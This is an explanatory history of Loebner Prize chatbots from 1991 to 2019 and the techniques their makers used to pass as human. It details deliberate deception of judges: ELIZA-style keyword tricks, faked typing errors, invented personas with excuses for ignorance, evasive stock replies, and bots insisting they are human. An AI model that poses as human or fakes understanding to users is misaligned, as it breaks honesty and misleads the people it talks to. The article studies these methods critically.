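# How Loebner Prize winning chatbots misled their judges

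## The contest's rules and Joseph Weintraub's winning program

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots, programs that hold a conversation by text. It ran from 1991 to 2019. Judges chatted with hidden partners and ranked them by how human they seemed, and the highest-ranked program won. Most of the winning programs understood little or nothing of what the judges typed. They relied on stored sentences, changes of subject, jokes, invented characters and faked typing errors.

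The contest was based on the "imitation game", which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by 2000 the average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

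Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass a full version of the test. According to Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), Loebner required the organisers to hold a contest every year and award a prize at each one. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was a referee at the first contest and later criticised it sharply. Because every contest had to have a winner, a program could win without convincing a single judge, as long as the other programs did worse.

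Entrants already had a method to copy. Joseph Weizenbaum had written ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s, and its best-known version played a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. Discover (1992) printed a typical session, in which the user types "You are not very aggressive" and ELIZA answers "What makes you think I am not very aggressive?" To produce that answer, the program finds the words "you are", changes them to "I am", copies the rest and adds a stock opening, all without understanding what aggression is. Elsewhere in the session, the word "father" triggers a question about the user's father. The ELIZA technique combines spotting keywords with turning the user's own sentences around, and in 1991 it still worked on newcomers. The organisers tried ELIZA on people who had applied to be judges, using a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half said they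 had been talking to a human, as Seibel reported in *Turing Test, Etc* (1992).

### The contest of 8 November 1991

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston. *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009) reprints an account by the contest's director, the psychologist Robert Epstein, which first appeared in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 13 No. 2 (1992), beside a transcript from the winning program's terminal. Epstein's committee, which included Weizenbaum, spent almost two years designing the contest. They planned for ten terminals, six for programs and four for confederates, the humans who act as hidden conversation partners. Faulty equipment eliminated two of the confederates, so the contest used eight terminals.

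Ten judges took turns at the terminals. The committee had found them through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than the ability to type, and had picked people with no expertise in computing. Shieber reported that each conversation lasted about seven minutes, half the time the committee had intended, but Epstein remembered the judges changing terminals about every thirteen minutes.

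Each judge ranked all the terminals from least to most human, and the program with the best median rank won. The judge then drew a line through the list to separate supposed computers from supposed humans. This line was for recording mistakes and had no effect on the prize. The committee told the judges beforehand that at least two terminals were human and at least two were not.

Two further rules protected the programs. Every terminal had a topic, chosen by the entrant, and the conversation had to stay on it, because Epstein and his colleagues thought an open-ended test would be a disaster for any program of the time. The judges also had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". On the eve of the contest, the referees were still trying to settle what that meant. One suggestion was to allow whatever a person might say to a stranger sitting next to them on an aeroplane. By that standard,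 a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket.

### A topic that excused nonsense

Most entrants named a subject, such as Burgundy wines, dry martinis or problems in relationships. Joseph Weintraub, a computer consultant from Queens who ran a small software company, entered a version of his commercial program PC Therapist under the heading "whimsical conversation".

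The effect of that choice is clearest beside a program that had a factual subject. When a judge at the dry martinis terminal asked what gin is made of, the program answered that it was not sure, then gave four more evasions, the last two identical. Anyone who offers to talk about martinis ought to know what is in gin, so each evasion was evidence of a machine. Whimsical conversation is a manner of talking, with no facts to get wrong, and a judge would more or less expect it to include non sequiturs, replies that do not follow from what was just said. As Shieber put it, when Weintraub's program failed to make sense it was "operating as advertised", and it occasionally stumbled on a reply good enough for the judge to seize on as the real thing.

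One exchange shows how the program produced its replies. Judge 10 remarked on the long day, said they were ready for some fun, complained about the weather and asked for a joke that could lift the clouds. The three-part reply, logged 79 seconds later, began with an old quip, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." This was a canned reply, written in advance, and either "weather" or "clouds" in the judge's message could have triggered it. Because the judge had asked for a joke about the weather, the quip passed for an answer. The program then switched the pronouns in the judge's sentence about fun, giving "now you think you're ready for some fun?", and put the stock opening "Why do you need to tell me" directly in front of it. The reply ended with a drawn-out "Groannnnnn", which a generous reader could take as a comment on the quip.

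The judge was not satisfied and typed "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" The program asked, among other things, what made the judge think "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" It had switched the pronoun in "aren't you" just as it would in any other phrase. In a conversation about wine, that mistake would have revealed that the judge was talking to a program.

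After the program repeated a whole sentence back almost unchanged, Judge 6 asked, "Are you repeating me just for laughs?" The program apologised for repeating itself and blamed a missing electronic organizer. Epstein thought this a fairly impressive recovery, though an apology stored under the word "repeating" would be enough to produce it. The judge's question is more interesting than the reply, because the judge helped the program by first thinking that a plain malfunction might be a joke.

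Accounts disagree about how PC Therapist produced its replies. According to Discover, it parsed its input, working out each word's part of speech and how the words related before settling on an interpretation. The transcripts show little sign of this. Two of the program's stock openings, "What makes you think" and "Does it please you to believe", also appear in the ELIZA session that Discover printed in the same article. Jason Hutchens, whose program HeX won the 1996 contest, could find no description of how PC Therapist worked, perhaps because Weintraub was selling it. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1996) concluded from its transcripts that it was probably nothing more than an ELIZA derivative. It did differ from ELIZA in its stock of material. Seibel, who bought and read the museum's printed transcripts, describes thousands of quotations and only a few rules for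 transforming what the judge had typed.

At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that trick the night before, and it counted as guile, which was against the rules. His second idea, asking the same question several times, was also against the rules, so he could not name a permitted question that would have exposed the program. Shieber called the entry unfalsifiable and an "artful dodge" of the rules, but added that Weintraub heartily deserved to win.

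He named the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program that simulated a paranoid patient. In an experiment that Colby and colleagues published in 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. The usual explanation is that paranoid patients are often unresponsive and change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, announcing a model of an autistic patient that did not respond at all and that, he noted, would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

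The comparison is a little unfair to PARRY. Hutchens describes a program that tracked the conversation and its own simulated state of mind, responded angrily when provoked, and brought up its own story about a bookie who had not paid. Weintraub's program had nothing this elaborate, but both programs played characters from whom people expect odd answers. Epstein similarly wrote that Weintraub's program simulated a jester, and that people give jesters the kind of latitude they give young children and absent-minded professors.

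### What the judges decided

Five of the ten judges classified Weintraub's program as human. Two made the same mistake about Colby and Peter Colby's program on romantic relationships, and one about a simulated seven-year-old. In total, eight of the sixty judgements about programs were wrong. Newspapers reported the five mistakes about Weintraub's program under headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the Turing test.

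Weintraub's program did not meet the committee's standard for passing, which required a median rank at least equal to a confederate's. It came third, behind both confederates. Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing, came first, and Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, came second.

Clay's result is odd because three judges took her for a computer. (Seibel counted two and ranked her the most human, but Shieber and Epstein, who both worked on the contest, agree that there were three and that Gozo came first.) One judge reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Clay often quoted long passages word for word, and her messages appeared on the screen all at once, which also suggested a machine. The program at the next terminal, by contrast, benefited from having no subject.

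The audience was harder to mislead. Spectators watched the conversations on large screens and could talk to one another, and 77 of them handed in forms. Like the judges, they ranked Weintraub's program third, but only five classed it as human, and ten left the question blank. Spectators who claimed expertise in computer science ranked the terminals much as the others did, which seems to conflict with Shieber's remark that experts could readily tell the programs from the people. Being able to discuss the conversations seems to have helped spectators more than training did, although they also had a running commentary.

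Shieber suspected that the broken equipment had added to the judges' errors. The loss of two confederates left only two humans, exactly the minimum the judges had been told to expect. A judge who mistook Clay for a computer and followed the instructions therefore had to call at least one program human to reach that minimum. But a judge who mistook a program for a human did not have to misclassify a confederate. Shieber guessed that this effect might explain one or two of the mistakes.

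Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instruction and marked only one terminal as human. He added that three of the five judges who mistook Weintraub's program for a human had ranked it above one or both confederates, and that the rule could have forced at most two mistakes. Shieber answered that those two cases were exactly his point, so they hardly differ on the number. Even if both forced mistakes were about Weintraub's program, three of the ten judges would still have called it human without pressure from the rules. Epstein's argument from the rankings is weaker, because in his published article he names only two of those five judges as having placed the program above a confederate.

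### Simulated typing

Before the contest, the committee argued for months over what it called the buffering problem. A message could appear on the judge's screen all at once, in "burst mode", or one character at a time, in "chat mode", with every slip and backspace visible. Weizenbaum, among others, thought that imitating human typing was trivial and irrelevant. The committee left the choice to the programmers and made sure that at least one confederate used each mode.

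Letter-by-letter display gave programmers an easy way to make a program seem human, which was to imitate typing. A judge watching a person type live sees them hesitate, hit wrong keys and go back to correct them. A program has its whole reply ready at once, so its letters would appear at an unnaturally even pace unless the programmer added a few random errors and pauses. These work equally well whatever the sentence says, and they also explain delays that a judge might otherwise attribute to processing.

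Seibel, writing within months of the event, gives the clearest contemporary description of Weintraub's method. The program would type a wrong letter and then back up to correct it, and the judge's terminal showed each keystroke. At least one rival program also made a typing error and backed up, but it then typed the correction ten times faster than any human could. Shieber's extracts from the transcripts contain apparent traces of Weintraub's deliberate errors, such as "pre]fer" and "therfore", but the conversations ran over modems, so a stray character could also be noise on the line.

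Epstein puts the simulation of human typing first among the reasons Weintraub won. Weintraub's program was the only one that did it well, and the one that botched it was recognisable as a computer from its typing alone. Clay's bursts also suggest that typing mattered. But the evidence comes from a single afternoon on which Weintraub's program also had the most forgiving topic, and no one tested the program without the typing errors.

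For years, other programmers could also make their programs imitate a person typing. In 2017 the organisers changed to message-by-message display, so a judge saw nothing until the partner had sent a complete message. A program therefore gained nothing by making a typing error and correcting it before sending. Programmers could still leave a misspelling in the finished text or delay sending it.

### 1995: no topics, same winner

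After the first contest, the committee worried that the label "whimsical conversation" had decided the result, and in 1992 it favoured programs with a clear subject. Weintraub entered under "men vs. women" and won. Education Week's *Answers* (1994) recorded his third victory, under "liberal or conservative". In that contest, judges mistook two of the five human participants for programs. A respectable topic had made little difference, since the program could treat it as whimsically as before.

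Thomas Whalen won in 1994 with a nearly opposite approach. His system, TIPS, answered questions on a particular topic from a store of prepared information, which suited a contest with fixed topics very well. The contest dropped its topic limits the following year. Loebner had asked for rule changes that the committee found objectionable, the committee disbanded, and he continued the contest without it. He later argued, in a chapter for Epstein and colleagues, that topic limits had let a program win on the strength of its topic rather than its cleverness, and had required someone to rule on whether each remark was on topic.

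The 1995 judges could ask anything, including the gibberish and repeated questions that Weintraub had named four years earlier as the way to expose his program. They all worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than before. Weintraub's still finished ahead of the other programs.

Whalen had prepared carefully for open conversation. He invented a character who knew little of the world, a university cleaner who could barely read, so he knew nothing from books or newspapers, and who worked nights, so he missed prime-time television. Whalen also gave the cleaner a story about a boss who was going to fire him, and stored answers to the questions a curious judge would ask about it. This went well when a judge followed the story. When asked where he worked, the cleaner named the building and listed his duties. Even a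 misunderstood question could produce an answer that suited the character. One judge, hearing that the cleaner had a bad stomach, asked whether he was "taking pepto", a stomach medicine, and the cleaner indignantly denied that he had ever stolen anything.

TIPS had few useful replies outside its story. When asked several questions about an insult it had just typed, it answered "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me". PC Therapist rarely fell back on such replies. When a judge asked who Muddy Waters was, meaning the blues singer, it gave a saying about people who drink only water and walk everywhere. When the judge asked what that meant, it replied, "What can't be cured must be endured." It also still used the opening "Why do you need to tell me", which it had tried on Judge 10 in 1991.

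Hutchens reports that Whalen believed he lost because he refused to use non sequiturs, at which Weintraub's program excelled. This is a losing competitor's explanation, reported second-hand, but the transcripts fit it. Neither program could reply sensibly once a judge left the prepared material. A judge could see this at once from the reply "Huh?", but could be less sure after a proverb about endurance. Hutchens thought Whalen's approach was more sophisticated. He suggested that another reason Weintraub won was that he had built his program to simulate conversation, whereas Whalen worked on systems that give people information.

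## Stored and borrowed replies in HeX, ALICE and Jabberwacky

Every program in the contest eventually received a sentence it could not handle, and Whalen's defeat suggested that "Huh?" was a poor reply. The programmers of three later winners found better replies in different ways. Jason Hutchens wrote many evasions for HeX, which won in 1996. Richard Wallace read logs of real conversations and wrote replies to what people typed most often for ALICE, which won in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky, which won in 2005 and 2006, saved sentences its users typed and reused them in conversations with other people.

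### HeX

Hutchens started HeX on 1 February 1996 and gave himself until the end of the month to finish it. He wanted to show that the contest was futile, reasoning that something must be wrong with it if a program built that quickly could beat rivals that had taken years. HeX won. A month slightly understates the work involved, because HeX's most complicated component, a sentence generator called MegaHAL, already existed. Hutchens also had the transcripts of every earlier contest.

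Hutchens studied the transcripts to find out what gave programs away, and the clearest sign was repeating a sentence word for word. People who hear the same question twice usually rephrase their answer or complain, but a program with one canned reply per keyword prints the same sentence again. A judge can notice this without knowing anything about computing. Hutchens therefore made HeX skip any stored reply it had already used. He also noticed that long replies looked more human than curt ones.

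The judges' questions followed very regular patterns. They nearly always ended in a question mark, most began with a word such as "what" or "where", and the rest began with one of about twenty verbs. HeX could therefore copy the end of a question into a prepared reply without processing its meaning. For example, it turned "What is a glooble?" into "I don't know what a glooble is". ELIZA used the same technique, but HeX's replies sounded more natural.

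Hutchens also learned from two earlier participants. Whalen wrote after losing in 1995 that judges ignored subjects the program brought up. The judges agreed that his program had the clearest personality but did not count this as a sign of intelligence. A journalist who was the top-ranked confederate in 1994 believed he had won by being irritable and openly rude. Hutchens therefore gave HeX some bad manners and modelled its persona, the invented character a chatbot presents, on himself. HeX introduced itself as Jason from Perth and complained about the cold.

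HeX took the judge's message one sentence at a time and worked down a list until something produced a reply:

1. It looked for keywords and a canned reply to them that it had not yet used.
2. It checked for common tricks, such as arithmetic or nonsense words, and gave a witty answer.
3. It had MegaHAL generate a sentence, and used it only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
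4. It put the judge's own words into one of hundreds of frames and sent them back as a non sequitur.
5. It accused the judge of bad grammar, or something of the kind.
6. If it had used up its accusations, it printed whatever MegaHAL produced.

After a successful reply, HeX sometimes added a gambit, a line that steered the conversation towards prepared material. It also had jokes ready for a judge who typed nothing.

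A sample conversation shows how HeX used the frames. When the user said he was feeling great, HeX answered, "If you are feeling great, it's your business, mate!" When he asked what it did, it replied, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" The rudeness makes a failure to answer look like a refusal. Hutchens reported that HeX fooled several PhD students, though it is hard to say what "fooled" means when they knew it was a program. Hutchens chose the sample himself, before the contest, so it doesn't show which of these devices impressed the judges.

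MegaHAL builds its sentences with a Markov chain, which is in effect a table of the words that have followed each pair of words in its source text. It uses the last two words to pick the next. Suppose the source text is only "the cat sat on the mat" and "my hat sat on the shelf". Then only "sat" can follow "the cat", only "on" can follow "cat sat", and only "the" can follow "sat on". Either "mat" or "shelf" can follow "on the", so MegaHAL picks one at random, and half the time it produces "the cat sat on the shelf", which is not in the source text. The output sounds roughly like English because every run of three words comes from real text, but nothing in the table represents cats or shelves.

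To make this babble seem relevant, MegaHAL takes keywords from the user's sentence, swaps words such as "you" and "me", and favours sentences that contain the most keywords. Hutchens explained in *how megahal works* that it uses two tables so that it can start at a keyword and build the sentence in both directions. One user asked it, "hey man, what are you on?" and got "A rich man once told me hey life's a funny thing." The reply contains both "hey" and "man", and the user answered that the rich man was probably right. Most of the conversation made much less sense. Hutchens also entered MegaHAL in the 1996 contest as a separate program, trained on transcripts of earlier contests, and expected it to come last.

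Hutchens predicted that the contest would never attract serious research. He argued that the judges had little time and that the grand prize was far out of reach, because Loebner had decided that a program must also handle sound and images to win it. In *Introducing MegaHal*, Hutchens and Alder (1998) still described the entrants as mostly hobbyists whose programs matched templates. HeX's win partly supports him, because a month of studying the judges was enough to win, but that work relied on five years of other people's transcripts.

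### ALICE

Wallace began ALICE in 1995, and more than 500 volunteers later contributed to it. Its replies are written in Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML), a format he designed. AIML's basic unit, the category, pairs a pattern that a user might type with a template for the reply. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, Wallace counted about 41,000 categories in ALICE, compared with roughly 200 in ELIZA.

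A pattern can include a wildcard, written as an asterisk, which stands for one or more words. The pattern `I NEED HELP *` has the reply "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" The reply fits whether the person needs help installing Linux or help with a marriage.

A template can also make the program rewrite the input in a simpler form and look it up again. Suppose a judge types "Yes, do you know who Socrates is?" and no pattern fits the whole sentence. The program falls back on the pattern `YES *`, whose template makes it reply to "yes" separately and then treat the remaining words as a new input. Those words match `DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS`, with "Socrates" in the wildcard's place, and the template turns them into `WHO IS SOCRATES`, which has a canned reply. The program then sends both replies together. A volunteer therefore has to write the line about Socrates only once, and the program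 can use it for every phrasing that someone has thought to reduce to "who is".

Wildcards also make it easy to match the wrong sentence. Bruce Wilcox, who later won the contest, designed his own chatbot language partly in reaction to AIML. Wilcox and Wilcox (2011) point out in *Suzette, the Most Human Computer* that a pattern meant to catch "I really love you", `* I * love you`, also catches "What I hate most is the way people love you."

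Wallace's main advantage over Weizenbaum was the web, which let thousands of people talk to ALICE. He found that they mostly typed the same things. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. About 2,000 words accounted for 95 per cent of the first words people typed, and a given first word had, on average, only about two choices for the second. So a writer who started with the most common sentences and worked down could cover a large share of conversations.

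Wallace called the procedure targeting. The program logged every input that had matched only a pattern with a wildcard and suggested a pattern one word longer. If someone had typed "I need help with my marriage", for example, it would suggest `I NEED HELP WITH *`, and Wallace or a volunteer could write a better reply or skip the suggestion. *Approximating Life*, a profile reposted by the Media Awareness Project, describes Wallace getting up before dawn each morning to watch the conversations on his screen.

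When an input matched only a bare wildcard, ALICE replied with a random line from a list of what Wallace called pickup lines, such as "What's your sign?" and "I like the way you talk." Wallace once compared about 40 of them as opening lines by how long the resulting conversations lasted, but he later lost the data. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations, and a question about the causes of the First World War led to the shortest.

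He was open about the evasiveness and compared it with the way politicians talk. When a reporter asks about schools, he wrote, the politician recites a memorised statement on education, as if the word "school" had set it off. ALICE could do the same. In his example, someone asks a question beginning "Do you think" about whether President Clinton should be impeached, and ALICE replies, "It depends what you mean by 'thinking.'" The best replies of this kind suggest that the speaker has understood the question, offend nobody, and fit hundreds of other questions.

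*A.L.I.C.E* (Shah, 2006) compares ALICE's conversations in the 2004 contest with those of the human confederates. According to *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009), each judge in the contests of 2004 to 2007 talked to a program and a human side by side for more than twenty minutes. ALICE opened with its name and the words "I am the human", and a confederate opened with the same formula. When a judge said he was a graduate student who studied a lot, ALICE asked what subject he was studying. Shah credits this question to a grammatical parser and a form of case-based reasoning, but Wallace said ALICE did no parsing, and a pattern beginning "I study" would be enough to produce the question.

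The same transcripts show the templates going wrong. When one judge gave his location as New York, ALICE replied, "Tell me a little about your life in New York." When another typed that he was visiting Dr Loebner but lived in New Jersey, ALICE asked about "your life in visiting Dr Loebner but you live in New Jersey". The wildcard had evidently captured the whole sentence, and the program had switched "I" to "you". A third judge correctly wrote "It's", and ALICE told him he must mean "it's" or "it is". AIML discards punctuation, so the program had probably removed the apostrophe before replying.

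ALICE's replies were also short, which Hutchens would have expected to be a handicap. In three of the four pairs of conversations, the confederate's messages averaged 17, 26 and 22 words, while ALICE's averaged 10, 9 and 12. In the fourth pair the averages were about equal, partly because ALICE gave an encyclopaedia definition of Buddhism when asked its opinion of it.

ALICE had some memory. A category could depend on the program's own last sentence, so "yes" after "Do you like movies?" led to "What is your favorite movie?" ALICE could also store a user's name, or whom "he" referred to. Wallace thought it rarely needed more memory than this, because most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning each reply depends only on the remark just before it.

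Wilcox and Wilcox retort that ALICE is stateless, so people who talk to it have no choice. They say that an AIML program asked twice whether it has any siblings will probably answer "Yes, I have a sister" both times, because the system has no built-in check for repetition and scripting extra answers by hand is usually too much work. They also found that only 55 of ALICE's 41,000 rules in 2005 belonged to a topic. If a user mentioned being an accountant, ALICE would ask a series of questions about accountancy regardless of the answers, apparently with no way out. The sister exchange is their own illustration and they had a competing product, but the 2004 transcripts support the general complaint. A judge asked ALICE how it had got there that day, received no answer, and typed, "Why don't you answer my question first?" ALICE replied in part, "No I do not answer your question first." A confederate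 had just used the word "absurd" when the same judge asked what was absurd about the contest, and the confederate gave a sensible explanation about earning money on a Sunday afternoon.

Still, ALICE won that year. A judge could notice repetition only within a single conversation, so two judges who received the same line about their life in some place could not have known. ALICE also had to beat only the other programs.

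Wallace concluded that ALICE passes the Turing test for some of the people some of the time. In 2001, one of the ten judges ranked it above a confederate. Most of its online visitors were what he called average clients, some of whom talked to it for hours. Computer experts were dissatisfied much more often. He thought this showed something about people, not that ALICE understood anything. In his view, people are for the most part "not 'really intelligent'" either and rely on stock responses for much of their small talk. That seems too quick, because although people do use stock responses, the confederate could explain a remark when asked about it and ALICE could not. Wallace also admitted that when a visitor told ALICE it must be a person, he could not tell whether the visitor believed it or was just testing the reply.

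### Jabberwacky

Wallace opposed letting the public teach ALICE its replies. In Slashdot's *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 2*, he argued that someone would have to remove all the bad answers: "It all comes down to editing." He also claimed that fifty people writing AIML would reach the goal sooner than a team building a machine that learned language like a child.

Carpenter, a British programmer who had written his first version in 1982, took the approach that Wallace distrusted. According to the program's website, quoted in *Jabberwacky* (Rettberg, 2004), it stores everything anyone has ever said to it, replies only with this learnt material, and has no hard-coded rules. It chooses a reply by "contextual pattern matching", which works roughly as follows. Suppose one user, asked "Are you tired?", answers "Always, I've got a baby." The program saves the answer along with what came before it. When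 someone else asks whether it is tired, the program searches for the saved exchange most like the current one and may print the line about the baby.

MegaHAL also learned from its users, but it took their sentences apart and made new ones, which were usually nonsense. Jabberwacky reused whole lines. These sound human because people typed them, and they keep any slang, impatience or sarcasm without a programmer having to imitate it. A judge will find nothing mechanical in a borrowed line by itself, and can only check whether it fits what came before.

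Carpenter entered Jabberwacky in the 2006 contest as a character called Joan. The Register's *Do Artificial Intelligence Chatbots look like their programmers?* (2006) printed part of the transcript. When a judge asked whether Joan was claiming to be not just human but the smartest human, Joan replied, "Yes, why, what did you think I was saying?", which sounds as natural as a confederate's reply. Joan also gave the right answers for two plus two and for the degrees in a triangle, which earlier users could easily have supplied. The judge then asked whether a triangle could have more than 180 degrees. Joan said probably not, and added, "You can change your opinion, but not your constitution." When the judge objected that this was a matter of physics and maths, Joan answered, "A five-ounce bird could not carry a one-pound coconut."

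The coconut line, which is loosely about physics, comes from the film *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, and presumably some user had once typed it. The Register complained that all Joan did was avoid questions, change the subject and insult people. That is harsh, since Joan had just answered two questions correctly, but at the end of the extract the program does avoid questions and change the subject.

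Carpenter acknowledged in *Bots Will Be Bots* that Jabberwacky, which borrowed replies from all its users, was "many things to many people", giving many names and talking in many different ways. Its stored replies came from a user with a baby, a user with no children, teenagers, pensioners and people who lied. If a judge asks about children twice in different words, the program may reply with two different people's answers. The method, as Carpenter described it, doesn't check whether those answers agree. Wallace's volunteers, by contrast, could edit ALICE's replies to fit one character.

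The same account explains why Jabberwacky insisted that it was human and accused its users of being bots. Most people who talked to it had said that they were human and that it was a bot, and the program repeated these claims to others. This habit was odd in ordinary use but useful in a contest where every entrant had to pass for human, and Carpenter did not have to write any of the lines himself. Carpenter also said that the program partly mirrors its users, because a person who talks in a certain way tends to get lines from people who talked the same way. A friendly judge would therefore get friendlier replies than a hostile one.

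News reports emphasised the claim that Jabberwacky learns. Twist (2003), in *Chatbot bids to fool humans*, wrote that it stood out because it learned more the more it talked. This is true in that its store grew, which improved its chance of finding a close match for any new remark. But Carpenter's description includes no way for it to check whether a line is true, and a joke about coconuts counts as learnt material just as much as a fact about the angles of a triangle.

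The method still did well in the contest. Carpenter's 2005 entry, George, had learned from website visitors and from chats with Carpenter himself. It beat three other finalists, and ALICE, the defending champion, came last, as BBC News reported in *Brit's bot chats way to AI medal* (2005). Mind Hacks' *Beware the Jabberwack, my son* (2005) found that year's transcripts surprisingly good in some places and "not so great" in others. A reader's comment there quotes a Guardian journalist who had caught himself half-assuming he was talking to a person. Conscious Entities' *the narcissus syndrome* (2006) similarly describes long stretches that seem plausible, if rather evasive, as long as the user does not deliberately try to trap the program.

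The contest judges' job was to identify the program, and it never fooled them well enough to win the grand prize. After Joan's win, Carpenter told the Taipei Times (2006) that, for practical purposes, people in working conditions would believe the program was human. Duncan Graham-Rowe, a judge, said there was still a long way to go but that Carpenter was "onto something".

Carpenter renamed the program Cleverbot in 2008, and its store kept growing. Wilcox and Wilcox put it at 45 million lines in 2011 and called the result a contradictory mash-up with no clearly defined personality. In a later article for Game Developer, Wilcox put the figure at more than 50 million and noted that Cleverbot had not qualified for the contest since 2010. He thought the store surely contained the line Cleverbot needed, but that the program had no good way of finding it. His own winning programs had around 16,000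 rules.

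## Invented characters and evasive answers in Bruce Wilcox's bots and Mitsuku

Bruce Wilcox, a programmer who had worked on AI for games, and his wife Sue, a writer, invented a person and then wrote what that person would say. Cleverbot, by contrast, used millions of borrowed lines that belonged to no particular character. The Wilcoxes' programs won the Loebner Prize four times, with Suzette in 2010, Rosette in 2011 and Rose in 2014 and 2015. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won in 2013 and every year from 2016 to 2019.

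Wilcox (2014) writes in *Winning the Loebner's* that a chatbot's task is to create the illusion that it understands and cares about what the user is saying, when it doesn't.

### From a life story to a script

*Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) explains how Bruce and Sue Wilcox created characters in ChatScript, Bruce's own chatbot language. Sue first wrote a biography of the character, covering family, work, tastes and formative incidents. The biography of Angela, a talking cat that came second in 2012, ran to 25 pages. Sue then turned each part into a topic, a set of first-person lines on one subject, in the order the character would say them if the user only nodded. Bruce converted her drafts into rules.

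ChatScript uses `t:` to mark gambits, the lines a character volunteers, as in `t: What food do you like?` The writer puts rejoinders, which are follow-ups to likely answers, below a gambit, and the program tries them only on the user's next message. If that message contains "beef", the program replies using the rule `a: (beef) A real rancher's meal.` A single keyword is enough because the program has just asked about food.

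Responders, the rules that handle users' own questions and remarks, need more careful patterns. The pattern `(!not I *~2 love *~2 you)` looks for "I", "love" and "you" in that order, allows at most two other words in each gap, and rejects any sentence containing "not". It accepts "I really love all of you" but not "I love steak but hate you". A writer can also name a group of words, so that `~meat` covers bacon, lamb and the rest in one rule. Wilcox and Wilcox calculated in their 2011 article that AIML needs twelve rules just to find "I", "love" and "you" with other words in between. Suzette's total of roughly 16,000 rules is therefore not as small as it looks next to ALICE's.

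By default, ChatScript deletes a rule for a user once the rule has produced a line. HeX also skipped replies it had used, but a program that tells its life story might also volunteer a fact it has already given in answer to a question. Wilcox and Wilcox solved this by letting rules share lines. Suppose the script contains the gambit `t: AGE () I am 30 years old.` and the user asks the character's age before the program has reached it. The responder uses the gambit's line through the command `^reuse(AGE)`, which also uses up the gambit, so the character will not volunteer its age again. The program also does not normally repeat anything it has said in the last 20 exchanges.

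The Wilcoxes compare the result to an old married couple who have heard all of each other's stories. A judge would never get that far. Wilcox estimated that a user gets through about two gambits a minute. At that rate, Suzette had enough for 32 hours, and a judge would use about fifty in a 25-minute round.

They could not predict which parts of the script a user would reach, so they wrote far more than any one person would see. One of Wilcox's scripts asks, "What's your favorite way to kill?" and has 25 rejoinders. Someone who answers "gibbet" gets the reply "Aren't those all rusty by now." The program has only matched one word, but because hardly anyone would give that answer, the user may well conclude that the program understood it. Yes-or-no questions and questions with two options are the easiest to prepare for, but too many in a row would reveal that the user was talking to a program,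 so Wilcox advised mixing in open ones.

### Quibbles and failing memories

Users said things that no rule covered, however much the Wilcoxes wrote. The programs answered these with quibbles, Wilcox's word for stalling replies. Suzette had about 3,000 rules for quibbles, nearly a fifth of its total. Some matched quite specific questions, such as whether the character had free will, which might get the reply "I did, but someone stole it yesterday." Others needed only the first words of a question, so anything beginning "does he" could produce "You'd have to ask him that." If none of these fitted, the later program Angela sorted the remark into one of about 40 types, such as agreeing or asking a personal question, and gave a stock reply for that type.

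When Suzette had no proper answer, it chose at random between a quibble, a one-line joke and the next gambit. Jokes and gambits can be entertaining, but they ignore what the user has just said, and Wilcox and Wilcox found that users disliked this. In one round of testing on a later bot, they removed the quibbles that answered statements, and the testers wanted some sign that the program had registered what they said. Their later programs therefore always quibbled first, then usually moved straight on to a gambit to keep control of the conversation.

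Suzette's life story also gave her an excuse for not knowing things. The character began as a technician on a Martian colony and later became an art student in Hawaii. The student turned out to be a clone whose implanted memories were breaking down. The Wilcoxes admit that this was confusing, but the failing memories could explain anything the character did not know, including what she had said a minute earlier. Whalen's night cleaner had excuses only for particular gaps.

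Readers of the technology site Slashdot tried the public version of Suzette after its win and posted the results under skwilcox's announcement, *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge*. One reader learned that Suzette was born in Calais, France, and asked where in France that was. The program replied, "It's that way," and mimed pointing east. When the reader asked again and then reminded it of its earlier answer, it said that it suffered from multiple personality disorder and could not be trusted.

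The excuses helped less when the program misread a remark without detecting the error. Another reader said he was "pretty tired", and Suzette answered, "Glad to hear you are in good health." It had probably counted "pretty" as a favourable word, since ChatScript has a list of thousands of such words for guessing how a user feels. Wilcox's accounts of the 2010 contest do not mention any judge hearing about the clone or the failing memories, so there is no good reason to credit that story with the win.

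### The judge who kept asking about the election

The 2010 final took place at a California State University campus. The four judges came from its engineering and computer science departments, and the human confederates were students from the same departments. In each 25-minute round, a judge talked to one program and one confederate and decided which was human.

In the first round, a bug made Suzette repeat the judge's messages until the round ended. The second round went well. In the third, the judge could not see Suzette's messages at first, and the organisers had to restart the judge's program.

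That judge then asked who Suzette was going to vote for in the election. He meant the race for governor of California but did not say so. Suzette had no useful answer and tried to deflect the question. It could not name a candidate when he asked for one either, and he kept repeating the question for almost the whole round, sometimes with small changes. The program pointed out that he was repeating himself and asked him to stop. Its replies sounded irritated, then angry and finally bored, and it threatened to end the conversation. Wilcox assumed the round was lost, but the judge chose Suzette as the human.

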